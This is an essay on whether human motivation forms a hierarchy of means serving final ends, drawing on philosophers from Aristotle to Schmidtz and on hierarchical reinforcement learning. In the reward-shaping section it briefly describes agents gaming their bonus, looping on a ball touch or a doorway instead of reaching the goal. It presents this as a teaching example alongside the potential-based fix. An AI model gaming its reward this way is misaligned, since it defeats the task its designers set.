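# Is human motivation a hierarchy of means serving final ends?

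## What the claim says and what would test it

According to the hierarchy claim, human motivation is a structure of means serving ends that people want for their own sake. The claim generalizes a familiar pattern in how people explain what they do. A person does one thing for the sake of another, wants that for the sake of a third, and eventually names something she just wants. Aristotle made this pattern a starting point of his ethics, and psychologists who study goals and economists who study choice work with versions of it.

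A nurse signs up for a night course in intensive care. She wants a promotion, and her hospital favours nurses with the certificate. She wants the promotion for the higher income, and the income to pay for her daughter's schooling. She also finds intensive care interesting. A goal graph shows each thing she wants as a dot, with an arrow from one dot to another wherever she wants the first because she believes it leads to the second. One path runs from the course to the promotion, then to the income, then to the schooling. A shorter path runs from the course to understanding intensive care.

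A terminal goal, also called a "final end" or "ultimate desire", is something a person wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal, or subgoal, is something a person wants because she believes it leads to something else she wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* treats the formation of instrumental desires as a causal process. For example, a desire for an espresso and a belief that the best espresso is on Main Street produce a desire to go to Main Street, which can combine with another belief to produce a third desire. Suppose that for the nurse, the schooling and the understanding are terminal goals and the rest are instrumental.

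People can want something both for its own sake and as a means to something else. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), a father wants his child to do well for the child's own sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. The nurse might likewise enjoy having money and also need it for school fees. So finding that a goal is useful for something else does not show that it is merely instrumental.

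### The five parts

The hierarchy claim bundles together five separate claims.

1. *Derivation*: an instrumental goal's pull depends on the goal it serves, and disappears when it no longer serves it.
2. *Termination*: every chain of reasons stops at a terminal goal.
3. *No loops*: no goal is, through any chain, a means to itself.
4. *Stability*: terminal goals stay the same across situations and over the period whose actions they explain.
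5. *Common scale*: one consistent ordering settles conflicts between terminal goals.

Derivation is the easiest to test, at least on paper, by cutting an arrow and seeing what happens to the goal at its tail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on desire, a rational person's instrumental desire grows with the strength of the desire behind it and with how useful the means appears. The simplest such rule multiplies the two. Suppose the nurse's desire for the schooling has strength 10, she thinks the course raises her chance of promotion by 0.5, and she thinks a promotion would raise her chance of affording the school by 0.8. That path gives her desire for the course a strength of 10 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4. If her interest in the subject adds 3, the total is 7. If the hospital then announces that the certificate will no longer count towards promotion, derivation predicts a fall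 from 7 to 3. Derivation has failed if the course still attracts her as much as before once she has absorbed the news, and no other desire has made up the difference. Her attendance the following Tuesday would not be enough to show this, since a strength of 3 may still get her there. Real desires do not have numbers like these, but an experimenter can often measure whether a desire has weakened.

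Termination is harder to observe. A researcher can keep asking the nurse "why?" until she has no more answers, but that doesn't show she has reached a terminal goal. The evidence against termination would be a chain that moves her to act but contains nothing she would still want if it led to nothing further. A chain that ends in mere habit would also count, for example if she goes on Tuesdays only because Tuesday is course night.

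A loop would be a case where someone wants one thing only as a means to a second and the second only as a means to the first. Many apparent loops disappear when the goals are dated. People eat to work and work to eat, but Monday's wages buy Tuesday's dinner and Tuesday's dinner fuels Wednesday's shift, so the chain never returns to the same goal. It would have to do so to count against the third part of the claim. A circle of preferences, in which someone picks A over B, B over C and C over A, is different. Those choices don't involve means and ends, and they are a problem for the common scale.

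A terminal goal can be stable without being constantly in mind. The nurse may not think of her daughter's school once during a night shift. Philosophers call a desire occurrent while it is playing some role in a person's mind, and standing while it is not; a man may want new skates for months and think of them only now and then. *Goal Systems*, a short statement of a psychological theory about how people mentally represent goals and means, describes wishes as shifting from one moment to the next, as people daydream or wander off to the fridge. Much of that shifting could be a change in which standing goal is active. Evidence against stability would be a terminal goal that appears, vanishes or changes strength with the setting, while the person has it in mind and her beliefs about what leads to what stay the same. Even that evidence should be treated with caution, because mood and tiredness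 affect how readily a parent acts for a child but presumably not how much the parent cares. However, a defender who attributes every fluctuation to attention or mood makes stability impossible to refute.

The common scale matters when terminal goals compete, as when the course takes an evening the nurse would otherwise spend with her daughter. A consistent ordering ranks A above C whenever it ranks A above B and B above C. Given enough consistent choices between pairs, decision theorists can work out how strongly a person prefers each thing to the others and write down a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that the person's choices maximise the expected number. Choices that go in a circle while beliefs and options stay fixed would count against this part of the claim, and so would a lasting inability to rank two ends. Feeling torn would not, since people can feel torn and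 still choose consistently.

One part of the claim can fail while the others hold, so evidence for one part is weak evidence for the whole. Suppose the nurse, years after her daughter has left school, still works for extra income that no longer serves any further end. Derivation has then failed for income, but if she has come to want money for itself, her present chains still terminate, contain no loops and may fit a valid ordering. (Whether stability has also failed depends on whether the period in question includes the change.) Or suppose she values running and being fit, each for its own sake, and each also helps her achieve the other. Those goals form a loop, yet every chain still reaches something she wants for itself. A person whose terminal goals differ between the ward and the home could have a tidy graph in each place but no stability across them. Someone with two fixed ends and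 a clear view of the means to each might lack only a common scale, and so have no consistent way of trading one end against the other.

### Stacks, trees and networks

Everyday explanations usually form a stack, in which each end has exactly one means: the course for the promotion, the promotion for the income, the income for the school. In a tree, one end can have several means, so the nurse might pay for the school out of a higher salary, weekend shifts and a loan, but each means still serves only one end. Her actual graph is neither a stack nor a tree, because arrows lead from the course to two ends. Psychologists call such an action a multifinal means, and a graph that contains them is a network. Shah and Kruglanski (1999), in *Aspects of goal-networks*, treat a person's goals and means as a network of associations that can be more or less complex.

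Shared means are compatible with the hierarchy claim, though they do refute the idea that motivation is a tree. In the nurse's network, her motivation to take the course comes from the goals it serves, both paths end in something she wants for itself, and no path returns to its start. The second arrow doesn't change her terminal goals or their ordering. However, shared means make the claim harder to test. The course kept a strength of 3 after the promotion dropped out, and an observer who did not know about her interest in the subject would have recorded a subgoal that persisted after its purpose was gone.

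Associations need to be treated separately because they have no direction. Höchli, Brügger and Messner (2018), in *How Focusing on Superordinate Goals Motivates Broad, Long-Term Goal Pursuit*, describe how thinking of a goal brings its means to mind, and carrying out the means brings the goal to mind. If reading a textbook reminds the nurse of her daughter's school, the two are connected in her memory, but that doesn't show which she wants for the sake of the other.

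### Other things called hierarchies

Psychologists use the word "hierarchy" for at least three orderings besides that of means and ends. The best known is an order of priority, in which people attend to some needs before others, as in Abraham Maslow's ranking of needs from the bodily ones up to self-actualization. A person may attend to hunger before esteem without eating in order to gain esteem.

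Another ordering groups motives by how alike they are. Talevich, Read and colleagues (2017), in *Toward a comprehensive taxonomy of human motives*, listed 161 motives and had 489 people in the United States sort them into groups by similarity. The researchers counted how often people put each pair of motives together and ran a cluster analysis on the counts. This produced a tree with 44 narrow clusters at the bottom and three broad ones at the top, which they named Meaning, Communion and Agency.

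This is careful work on a large sample, but it measures how similar goals are, not which goals serve others. Participants were told to set their own values aside and sort the goals by common themes, and no one asked them which goals they pursued as means to other goals. The method also produces a tree from any set of similarity counts, so the tree shape by itself is no evidence that motivation is hierarchical. The nurse's goals show how much the two orderings differ. Getting an education and succeeding in one's occupation fall under Agency, being a good parent falls under Communion, and being curious falls under Meaning, so her arrows run from one branch to another. "Providing for one's family" landed in the cluster for money and wealth, well away from being a good parent, though many people presumably provide for their families in order to be good parents.

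The remaining ordering is the nesting of small actions in larger ones, which Uithol, van Rooij and colleagues call the action hierarchy in *Hierarchies in Action and Motor Control*. An action divides into subactions, and those divide into smaller ones. Cutting an onion, for example, is part of preparing a meal. Parts are often also means, which makes the two orderings easy to confuse, but a part need not be a means. Singing the second verse is part of singing the song but does not lead to singing the song. Philosophers make a similar point about instances. When someone who wants to be civil refrains from shouting at a drunk in the street, holding back is itself the civil act, not a step towards civility. They call the wish to hold back a realizer desire. It depends on the wish to be civil much as an instrumental desire would, although no causal step separates holding back from being civil.

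Some models mix the order of abstraction with the order of means and ends. Höchli and colleagues arrange goals by how abstract they are, from "do 40 push-ups on Wednesday afternoon" up through "be in good physical shape" to "be healthy", and treat the lower goals as means to the higher. The two orders agree in that example, but they can differ, as when a man pursues something as abstract as financial security to keep one particular house.

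### What evolution favoured, and what would justify the action

The word "ultimate" is ambiguous because biologists also use it for evolutionary explanations. In *Human motivation is organized hierarchically, from proximal (means) to ultimate (ends)*, Dubourg, Chambon and Baumard (2025) argue that psychologists should combine theories of hierarchical goals with evolutionary science to explain actions that seem unconnected with any adaptive goal. Their commentary is a reply to *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher order behavior*, in which Murayama and Jach call on psychologists to unpack the "black box" of motivation. Evolution may well explain why people have the terminal goals they have, but that would not show that adaptive goals are at the top of anyone's goal graph.

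The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson made this point using parental care, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on altruism recounts. Natural selection could give parents a desire for their children's welfare that serves no further desire, including any desire to reproduce, because parents who have it leave more descendants. The nurse could care just as much about her daughter's schooling if the daughter were adopted. For the hierarchy claim, an adaptive goal counts as terminal only if the person actually wants it.

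The word "reason" causes a different confusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates reasons that favour an action from reasons that move the agent. In its example, a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason in its favour, but a corrupt minister might introduce it because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. Similarly, a shortage of intensive-care staff may be an excellent reason for the nurse to take her course without being any part of why she takes it. Only the reasons that move her belong in the graph. But people can answer "why are you doing that?" with either kind of reason, and they have obvious motives for giving the one that sounds better.

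### Which studies bear on which part

Philosophical arguments mostly concern termination and loops, that is, whether a chain of reasons could move anyone if it never ended or went in a circle. Formal models of learning, including those that build multi-step courses of action called options, show how subgoals could get their motivating force from a final reward. They show that such a system can work, but not whether people are built that way. The most direct evidence on derivation comes from experiments that change the value of an outcome, or break its link with an action, and then measure whether people or animals still perform the action. Histories of motives that outlast their purpose, and experiments that pay people for things they already enjoy, provide evidence on both derivation and stability.

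To find out which of two goals is terminal, an experimenter has to offer a way of getting one without the other. The psychologist Daniel Batson did this with helping, by giving people who felt sympathy for a sufferer an easy way to leave. Studies of ambivalence and of circular choices test the common scale. Surveys and diary studies of needs record what people want, when, and in what order. These records help test priority and stability but give little information about the arrows, since two goals can rise and fall together without either being a means to the other. Experiments that vary the situation test stability more directly. Experiments on self-explanation matter to all five parts because they test how far to trust people's answers when they are asked why they want something, and a graph like the nurse's usually rests on such answers.

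## Philosophical arguments about final ends

The oldest argument about final ends is that wanting one thing for the sake of another must stop somewhere. Aristotle argues in *Nicomachean Ethics* that if we chose everything for the sake of something else, the process would go on to infinity and our desire would be "empty and vain". Hume makes the same argument through an imagined conversation in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). If you ask a man why he exercises, he will say that he wants to keep his health. If you ask why he wants health, he will say that sickness is painful. If you then ask why he hates pain, he can't give a reason, and Hume thinks there is none. The man might instead have said that he needs his health for his work, his work for money, and money for pleasure, but he could give no further reason for wanting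 pleasure. Hume concludes that one thing can't always be the reason for wanting another, so people must want something on its own account.

Philosophers call this a regress argument. It runs as follows.

1. A person wants something.
2. She wants it at least partly for its own sake, or only for the sake of something else.
3. If she wants it only for the sake of something else, she wants that other thing too, and step 2 applies to it.
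4. So her chain reaches something she wants for its own sake, or returns to a goal already in the chain, or goes on forever.
5. No chain goes on forever.
6. Therefore her chain stops or loops.

Aristotle and Hume both conclude that the chain stops, but this doesn't follow from step 6 alone. They also have to exclude loops, which neither passage mentions.

Step 5 also needs defending. A person has only so many goals, so a long enough chain of them must return to an earlier one. But someone can follow a rule that keeps producing new goals, such as saving this year in order to save more next year, without having the whole series in mind. The multiplying rule from the previous section shows why such a person would be odd. Suppose each desire has 0.8 times the strength of the desire it serves, and the first has a strength of 4. The desire ten links further on must then have a strength of about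 37, and the one fifty links on about 280,000. If there is any limit to how strongly people can want things, the first desire can't have any strength above zero. A loop of purely instrumental goals has the same problem, since each goal's strength would have to equal itself multiplied by a number smaller than one.

This calculation gives a fairly exact sense to Aristotle's "empty", but it assumes that a means gets its motivating force from the goal it serves. If a means can keep motivating someone whatever happens to that goal, a chain with no final goal could still move them. The calculation also assumes that some of the means might fail. If every means were certain to work, all the desires in an endless chain could have the same strength, though nothing would explain why they had that particular strength.

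Even a sound regress argument would show only that every chain stops somewhere, not that they all stop at the same goal. One of the nurse's chains can stop at her daughter's schooling and another at understanding intensive care. When Aristotle speaks of "the chief good", he has already supposed that there is some end for the sake of which we want everything else. Hume's two chains end in avoiding pain and in pleasure, and he adds virtue, which he says people want without any reward beyond the immediate satisfaction it gives.

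### Mill on money and virtue

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill holds that happiness, by which he means pleasure and the absence of pain, is the only thing people desire as an end. He also admits that people desire money and virtue for themselves. He argues that people at first want money only for what it will buy, but come to want it for itself because they associate it with those things. The desire to have money is often stronger than the desire to spend it, and can keep growing while the desires for the things it would buy fade. According to Mill, people likewise first value virtue for the pleasure it brings and the pain it prevents, and some then come to love it for itself.

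Mill reconciles this with his doctrine by saying that money and virtue have become parts of happiness. He thinks happiness is made up of ingredients, such as music and health, and that people want each ingredient for itself and not as a step towards the total. In the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore calls Mill's admissions a "naked and glaring contradiction" of the claim that people desire only pleasure. Coins are not feelings, so they can't be part of a pleasant feeling. Mill might answer that the ingredient is having the money, since he says that merely possessing it makes the miser happy. But that leaves the original dispute over whether the miser wants the possession itself or the happiness it gives him.

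Whoever wins that exchange, the miser is in the same position as the nurse who keeps working for extra income after her daughter has left school. Derivation no longer holds for money, which Gordon Allport later called functional autonomy, but termination still holds.

Mill's account of habit is a more serious problem for Termination. He distinguishes will from desire, and allows that a person with a settled purpose may carry it out without thinking of the pleasure it will bring, even when that pleasure has much diminished. Sometimes, he says, we desire a thing only because we will it. Mill insists that the will began as an offshoot of desire. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the present chain ends in a desire. The regress argument doesn't solve this problem, because it starts from something a person wants.

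### Means that become ends, and ends that become means

John Dewey rejected the sharp line between means and ends. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he describes a continuum in which every end, once reached, becomes a condition for what the person does next, and each step along the way is her end while she is working on it. On this view, the difference between means and ends is one of time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* illustrates his account of where ends come from with a hungry newborn who at first cries without any purpose. Once the infant notices that crying brings food, it starts to cry in order to be fed.

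Dewey also used Charles Lamb's comic tale of villagers who discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and who then burn down a house whenever they want more. He argued from it that nobody can sensibly value an end without regard to the means. A defender of the hierarchy claim can agree, because someone with several terminal goals will consider how the means to one affect the others. Villagers who want pork also want somewhere to sleep, so they have a reason not to burn down houses to get it.

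Dewey's continuum does not distinguish what a result leads to from what someone wants it for. The nurse may know that her daughter's schooling will probably lead to a job, and still want her daughter to have the schooling whether or not it does. Dewey also accepted that people value some things for themselves. In *Educational Values*, a chapter of *Democracy and Education*, he writes that pupils should at some time appreciate arithmetic, as much as poetry, on its own account, and that if they never do, they will make poorer use of it as a means. His challenge to the hierarchy claim is about stability. If people find out what they want partly by finding out what it takes to get it, their ends may change while they are planning how to achieve them.

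In *Gradation, Integration, and Mutation*, Ralph Barton Perry similarly argued against philosophers who rank final ends above means. He could find no interests that are "inherently independent". People eat to live or live to eat, and play games for fun or for money. Even the interest in staying alive can depend on something else; otherwise it would make no sense to ask what makes life worth living.

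Perry is right that one can't tell whether a goal is terminal from the kind of goal it is. A psychologist who classes food as a means and knowledge as an end will be wrong about the gourmet, who eats for the sake of the food, and the student who learns only to pass an exam. But termination requires only that each chain end in some goal, which can be dinner for one person and truth for another. Perry accepted that means and ends differ, and claimed only that any interest can move from one role to the other. Stability would fail if the same person's interests switched roles from week to week, but his examples don't show how often that happens.

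### Wanting to have something to want

Unlike Hume, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, grants that a person might conceivably want everything just for the sake of something else, without end. Such a person would be busy but would never reach anything he wanted for itself, and he would have no sense of real achievement. Frankfurt infers that people need final ends, and he believes that love supplies them. His inference is about what a satisfying life requires, and some people may not have such a life.

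Richard Moran (2007) doubts that anyone could live the life Frankfurt imagines. His *Review Essay on The Reasons of Love* discusses a book in which Frankfurt makes the same argument. A man might go to work to pay the rent, and pay the rent to have somewhere to live, but Moran doesn't see how this series of reasons could go on without reaching something the man values in itself. He adds that an activity that is never finished, such as raising children or playing music, need not feel empty.

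If Moran is right, a chain of means is nearly guaranteed to end in something wanted for its own sake, but this shows less than Frankfurt hoped. Frankfurt wanted final ends to hold a person's will together over time. Moran points out that people who play tennis for its own sake may play half-heartedly or lose their taste for it. The claim that an end organises a person's whole life is much stronger than the claim that the person wants it for its own sake, and would need its own argument.

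Frankfurt (2009), in *On the Usefulness of Final Ends*, gives another reason for thinking that final ends matter, and the paper takes its title from it. Final ends are useful because they give us something to do. His example, quoted by Schmidtz (2008) in *Choosing Ends*, is a person who could do a great deal of good just by pressing a button. Frankfurt thinks a life spent pressing it would be less meaningful than one devoted to a smaller good that took complex and varied work. This sounds circular, because we would do the work to achieve the end but have the end in order to have work to do.

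David Schmidtz removes the circularity by separating the reasons for choosing an end from the reasons for pursuing it. In his example, a teenager called Kate wants a career but doesn't know which one. She settles on surgery and in time pursues it for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her original goal of settling on a career a maieutic end, from the Greek for midwifery, because a person achieves it by coming to have other ends. Once Kate has a career, she no longer pursues that goal. She still wants to be a surgeon, because that desire never depended on her continuing to want to find a career.

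A critic might say that whatever drove Kate to choose surgery must still drive her. Schmidtz replies that this would be a psychological fact, if it were a fact at all, and he offers a case that casts doubt on it. Suppose a man cultivates a love of writing because it will help him get a university post. Presumably, he could still want to write after he retires.

Schmidtz then builds a larger circle. People choose final ends in order to have something to live for, which helps them survive, and survival lets them pursue their final ends. Each end in the circle has a justification and none is simply given, though people may have started from a bare instinct to survive. The hierarchy claim does not forbid this kind of circle. Kate stays alive in order to operate, and she operates for its own sake, so the chain of things she pursues stops at surgery. The circle closes only when we add her reasons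 for having taken up surgery. A goal graph like the nurse's leaves those reasons out because its arrows show what a person now wants each thing for.

### Games and arbitrary goals

In a game, a person can choose an end and pursue it within a single afternoon. In *Games and the Art of Agency* (2019), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes striving play, in which a player takes on the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. Other players may care about winning itself, or about a prize. A striving player doesn't much mind afterwards whether she won, but she has to try to win, because otherwise there is no struggle. If she eases off to make the match last longer, she spoils the struggle. Nguyen finds a similar absorption in the goal in Sign, a game in which players invent a sign language. A player can forget the fiction and become wholly absorbed in getting a message across.

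Nguyen describes winning a game as a disposable end, one that a person can drop without much damage to her lasting values. Elisabeth Camp, in a commentary on his work, notes that disposable ends are common outside games. People take up knitting, kickboxing or cooking for the sake of health or company, and the hobby serves that purpose best if they focus on the activity itself.

The player's desire to win serves the struggle, but winning itself does not, since it ends the struggle. Winning isn't a lasting terminal goal either, because she adopted it an hour ago and will drop it when the game ends. To represent this, the goal graph would need an arrow that starts from a desire, whereas its arrows so far have all started from the things desired. With that addition, a defender of the hierarchy can still claim that the goal of winning is derived in a way, so the player should stop caring who wins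 when the game stops being fun. The existence of sore losers suggests that people sometimes keep caring after that point.

*In Praise of Folly* (Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2024) argues that people readily adopt goals with no apparent use, including goals that would teach them nothing, and that this readiness is valuable. A goal structures thinking by setting a problem and letting a person judge which plans would solve it. Even a foolish or impossible goal can prompt ideas that the person or others later use for something else. This benefit may explain why people adopt goals so freely, but it doesn't make better thinking anyone's final end. A child who decides to cross the playground without touching the white lines wants to avoid the lines, and she need not want or know about any benefit to her reasoning.

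### Enjoyment at the top

A defender may answer that the miser enjoys his money, Kate enjoys surgery and the player enjoys the struggle, so enjoyment is the one terminal goal and everything else is a means to it. The drawbacks of this reply depend on what "enjoyment" means.

Mill says that desiring a thing for itself and finding it pleasant are two names for the same psychological fact. If so, "she did it because she would enjoy it" adds nothing to "she did it because she wanted to". A nurse who gives up her evenings for a course and one who stays at home equally confirm the theory that pleasure is the only final end. The hierarchy has a single top only because every want is called a want for enjoyment, and that label doesn't help predict what anyone will do. It also doesn't provide a common scale for working out how much of one thing would make up for losing another.

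Enjoyment might instead be a feeling, distinct from the things that cause it. The claim could then turn out to be false, because it implies that people would trade any of their goals for an easier source of the same feeling. If the nurse wants the schooling only for the satisfaction it will give her, she should be just as willing to have someone deceive her into thinking that her daughter is at school. Most parents would presumably refuse, although what people say about such an offer is weaker evidence than what they would do if they received one.

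Schmidtz observes that we get happiness by pursuing ends we care about for their own sake, and that if we did not care about them independently, achieving them would give us nothing to be happy about. This can't be true of all enjoyment, since a warm bath is pleasant even if we had no prior desire for one. Where it is true, as in the player's case, the enjoyment depends on her wanting something other than enjoyment for its own sake, at least for a while, so enjoyment can't be her only terminal goal.

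Mill could keep happiness at the top of the hierarchy without treating surgery or virtue as a mere means, because he says that things desired for their own sake can be parts of happiness. But "happiness" then names a list of final ends, and the list changes when someone comes to want money for its own sake.

### What remains a question of fact

Philosophical argument can show that some structures of motivation are incoherent. Given derivation and some doubt about every means, a person's goals can't all be purely instrumental. But this doesn't establish whether a person has one terminal goal or thirty, or whether her ends stay fixed or she takes up new ones because she needs something to do. The nurse could sign up for the course in any of these cases. Schmidtz says that his models depict a possibility, not an invariant feature of human nature.

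Mill also calls it "a question of fact and experience" whether people desire anything for itself besides pleasure and freedom from pain. He thought practised self-observation, helped by observing others, would answer it, and he was confident that every chain of means would prove to lead finally to pleasure. Frankfurt also worked largely by reflecting on ordinary experience, but he concluded that the chains lead finally to love.

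## Subgoals in hierarchical reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the part of computer science that studies how an agent can learn, by trial and error, to collect as much reward as possible. The agent can be a robot, a program or a simplified model of an animal. Programmers have to spell out how a distant goal makes a nearer one worth pursuing, so the field has exact models of subgoals. These models show what a hierarchy of means and ends needs in order to work and how it can go wrong, though only experiments on people can show whether human motivation works the same way.

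### States, rewards and values

At each step the agent is in some state, such as a square on a grid, and takes an action, such as moving to an adjacent square. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, a number that is often zero. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the largest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. If the discount factor γ (gamma) is 0.9, a reward from the next move counts in full, one from the second move counts for 0.9 of its size, and one from the third counts for 0.81.

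Suppose the agent stands just outside a doorway, and a goal with a reward of 10 lies three steps past the doorway. The goal is four moves away, so if the agent goes straight there and the discount factor γ is 0.9, its starting square has a value of 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29. The doorway has a value of 8.1, and the two squares beyond it have values of 9 and 10. Only the last move brings any reward, but an agent that knows these values can find the goal by always moving to the best neighbouring square. Murphy (2025) uses a similar corridor in *Reinforcement Learning* to show what the discount does. If γ is 0, only the square next to the goal has any value. If γ is 1, all the squares have the same value, so the agent can't use the values to tell which way to go.

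The values of an agent that acts as well as possible satisfy the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max E[r + γV(s′)]

The value of a state s is the expected sum (E) of the next reward r and the discounted value of the next state s′, under the action that makes this expected sum largest. Because of the discount, squares that give no reward and lead only to one another have no value, as a loop of purely instrumental goals has none in the regress argument.

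*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) compares the rewards in these models to an animal's primary rewards, which evolution has wired in, and the learned values to secondary rewards, which attract the animal because they predict primary ones. A secondary reward is close to an instrumental goal in the hierarchy claim.

### Options

It is impractical to plan a long journey one movement at a time. Someone deciding whether to travel to a distant city doesn't think about the muscles she will use to pick up the phone and call a taxi. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) introduced the term "option" for a course of action that can last many steps. An option consists of an initiation set I, which contains the states where the agent may start the option; a policy π, which gives the probability of each action while the option is running; and a termination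 condition β, which gives the probability that the option stops in each state. For example, an option for opening a door can start wherever there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option stops when the door is open.

A single action counts as an option that always stops after one step, so the agent can compare long and short courses of action directly. The value of taking option o in state s is

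Q(s, o) = E[r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′)]

where k is the number of steps the option takes, r is the discounted reward collected on the way, s′ is the state where it stops, and o′ is the best option to take next. Suppose the agent is in a room five steps from the doorway in the earlier example. Going to that doorway earns nothing on the way and ends in a state worth 8.1, so the option is worth 0.9⁵ × 8.1 = 4.78. The room has another exit only two steps away, but from there the goal is ten moves off, so that exit has a value of 3.87 and the option of going to it is worth 0.81 × 3.87 = 3.14. The agent should take the farther exit.

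Sutton and colleagues tested this on a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, in which a third of the agent's moves went in the wrong direction. They gave the agent two options in each room, one for each exit. To plan a route, the agent started with a value of zero everywhere except at the goal and applied the Bellman equation to every square in repeated rounds. Accurate values spread from the goal by one square per round when the agent planned with single moves, but with the options they covered the adjacent rooms after one round and the whole grid after two.

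This was a favourable case because the goal was itself a hallway. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could not solve the problem, but together with single moves they still gave nearly correct values everywhere by the fourth round. The agent could use the same eight options for both goals. The other advantage of options is that a skill learned for one purpose can be reused for another. However, extra options also give the agent more to consider, which sometimes slows planning.

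### Paying the agent for reaching a subgoal

In those tests the researchers had written the options' policies themselves. An agent can also learn them if it gets an internal reward for reaching the place where the option should end. Researchers call this a pseudo-reward, because it trains the option's policy without counting towards the total that the agent is ultimately trying to maximise. Sutton and colleagues gave each hallway option a pseudo-reward of 1 for reaching its target hallway and 0 for reaching anywhere else outside the room. The agent learned how to reach each hallway by wandering at random through a building in which every real reward was zero.

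An agent can therefore learn how to reach a state before it has any reason to go there. Similarly, a student nurse practising on an orange aims at a clean injection, although nobody needs the orange injected. The pseudo-reward shapes how she gives the injection, but whether to give one at all depends on what it would achieve, which Q represents in the equation above.

Sutton and colleagues chose the subgoals by hand and left open where an agent would get its own. Some later systems don't use named subgoals. *OneDemo* (2026) describes one of them, the Option-Critic architecture, which adjusts both the policies of its options and their stopping points directly from the reward for the whole task. Its options are stretches of behaviour that work well together, and the agent need not be aiming for the point where one stops. Nested chunks in a person's behaviour are therefore only weak evidence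 that the person has nested goals.

### The cost of sticking to an option

In another test by Sutton and colleagues, the agent had to cross an open space as fast as possible, using seven options that each led to a landmark. The best route from landmark to landmark took 600 steps, whereas an agent that could choose its direction at every step would have needed 425. The researchers then let the agent drop an option whenever another had a higher value by its existing estimates. It began to cut the corners of its route and needed 474 steps. They proved that if the values are correct, dropping options this way never lowers the expected reward, and raises it whenever there is some chance of a switch.

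*On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) divides the loss from committing to subtasks into two parts, one from acting under that commitment and one from learning under it. In its example, each move has a reward of −1. An agent that finished each subtask before choosing the next, both in training and afterward, had an expected total reward of −12. When it could choose again at every step, without further training, its total rose to −11. An agent trained from the start to choose at every step reached −8, but its total fell to −14 when it had to finish each subtask. Its way of choosing subgoals was the best one only when it could change course partway through a subtask.

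Liu and Jing prove that choosing again at every step is at least as good as keeping to a chosen subtask in hierarchies with two levels, and in deeper ones where the top task can directly choose any subtask that the lower tasks can. They show with a counterexample that it can be worse in deeper hierarchies without this property, where the lower tasks may pursue different rewards from the tasks above them. They also recommend keeping to a subtask while the agent is still exploring, because this leads it to places that single moves would seldom reach. Their calculations assume that choosing takes no effort, which presumably isn't true for people.

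Commitment complicates the test of derivation. If the nurse carries on with her course as keenly as before once the certificate no longer counts towards promotion, she may be running an option to its end without checking whether it still serves its purpose. In that case, she would be expected to finish the course but not sign up for the next one.

### Bonuses for making progress

A programmer can try to speed up learning by rewarding the agent for progress towards the goal. Computer scientists call this reward shaping, and it can go wrong. Murphy gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win the game.

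The agent outside the doorway can fail in the same way. Suppose it gets a bonus of 2 every time it enters the doorway. If it goes in and continues to the goal, it earns 2 + 7.29 = 9.29. But going out and coming back in takes only two steps, so circling forever is worth 2 + 2 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.81² + ... = 2/(1 − 0.81) = 10.53. The agent will therefore circle and never reach the goal. With a bonus below 1.71 it would still go on to the goal, but the programmer would have to know the layout of the building to calculate that limit.

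In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a kind of bonus that avoids this problem in any layout. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, restates their theorem. The programmer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state. For each move from a state s to a state s′, the agent gets an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

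The theorem states that, under standard conditions, any policy that is optimal with these extra rewards is also optimal without them.

If the doorway now has a potential of 2 and every other square has a potential of 0, stepping into the doorway gives a reward of 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8. Stepping out again, in either direction, gives 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2, which is discounted to −1.8 because it comes one step later. Each circle therefore adds up to zero. Going straight to the goal is still worth 7.29, as it was before the programmer added anything. Waiting in the doorway doesn't help either, since each step there brings a penalty of 0.2, and the discounted penalties eventually add up to the 1.8 the agent gained by entering.

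The same thing happens for any choice of potentials. Each move adds the discounted potential of the state it reaches to the agent's total reward, and the next move subtracts the same amount. Over a long run of moves, these amounts cancel, leaving only the potential of the starting state, which no policy can change.

If the goal stops giving reward, an agent with the flat bonus of 2 still gains by going to the doorway and circling there, so the doorway has become a terminal goal. With the potential-based bonus, entering the doorway adds nothing to the agent's total reward, whatever it does next, so the doorway remains instrumental.

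Wiewiora proved that a potential has the same effect on a standard learner as raising its initial estimate of each state's value by Φ(s). Given the same experiences, a learner with the bonuses and a learner with the higher initial estimates make the same corrections, and under nearly all the usual rules for choosing actions, they choose each action with the same probability. The potential therefore works like a first guess about where the rewards are, which experience can correct, though a bad guess can make learning very slow.

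Pleasure in progress may therefore not show that a person wants each step for its own sake. The nurse may feel a small thrill each time she passes a module. But if failing one she had already passed would hurt about as much as passing it pleased her, the thrill could be like a potential, and the promotion could still be all she wants.

### When it helps to want the means

The shaping theorem is about optimal policies, but real agents may lack the time, memory or foresight to find one. Singh and colleagues asked what reward a limited agent should have. They separated the agent's reward, which drives its learning, from its fitness, which measures how well it does over its lifetime by an outside standard. For a given kind of agent and range of environments, the optimal reward is the one that produces the highest average fitness.

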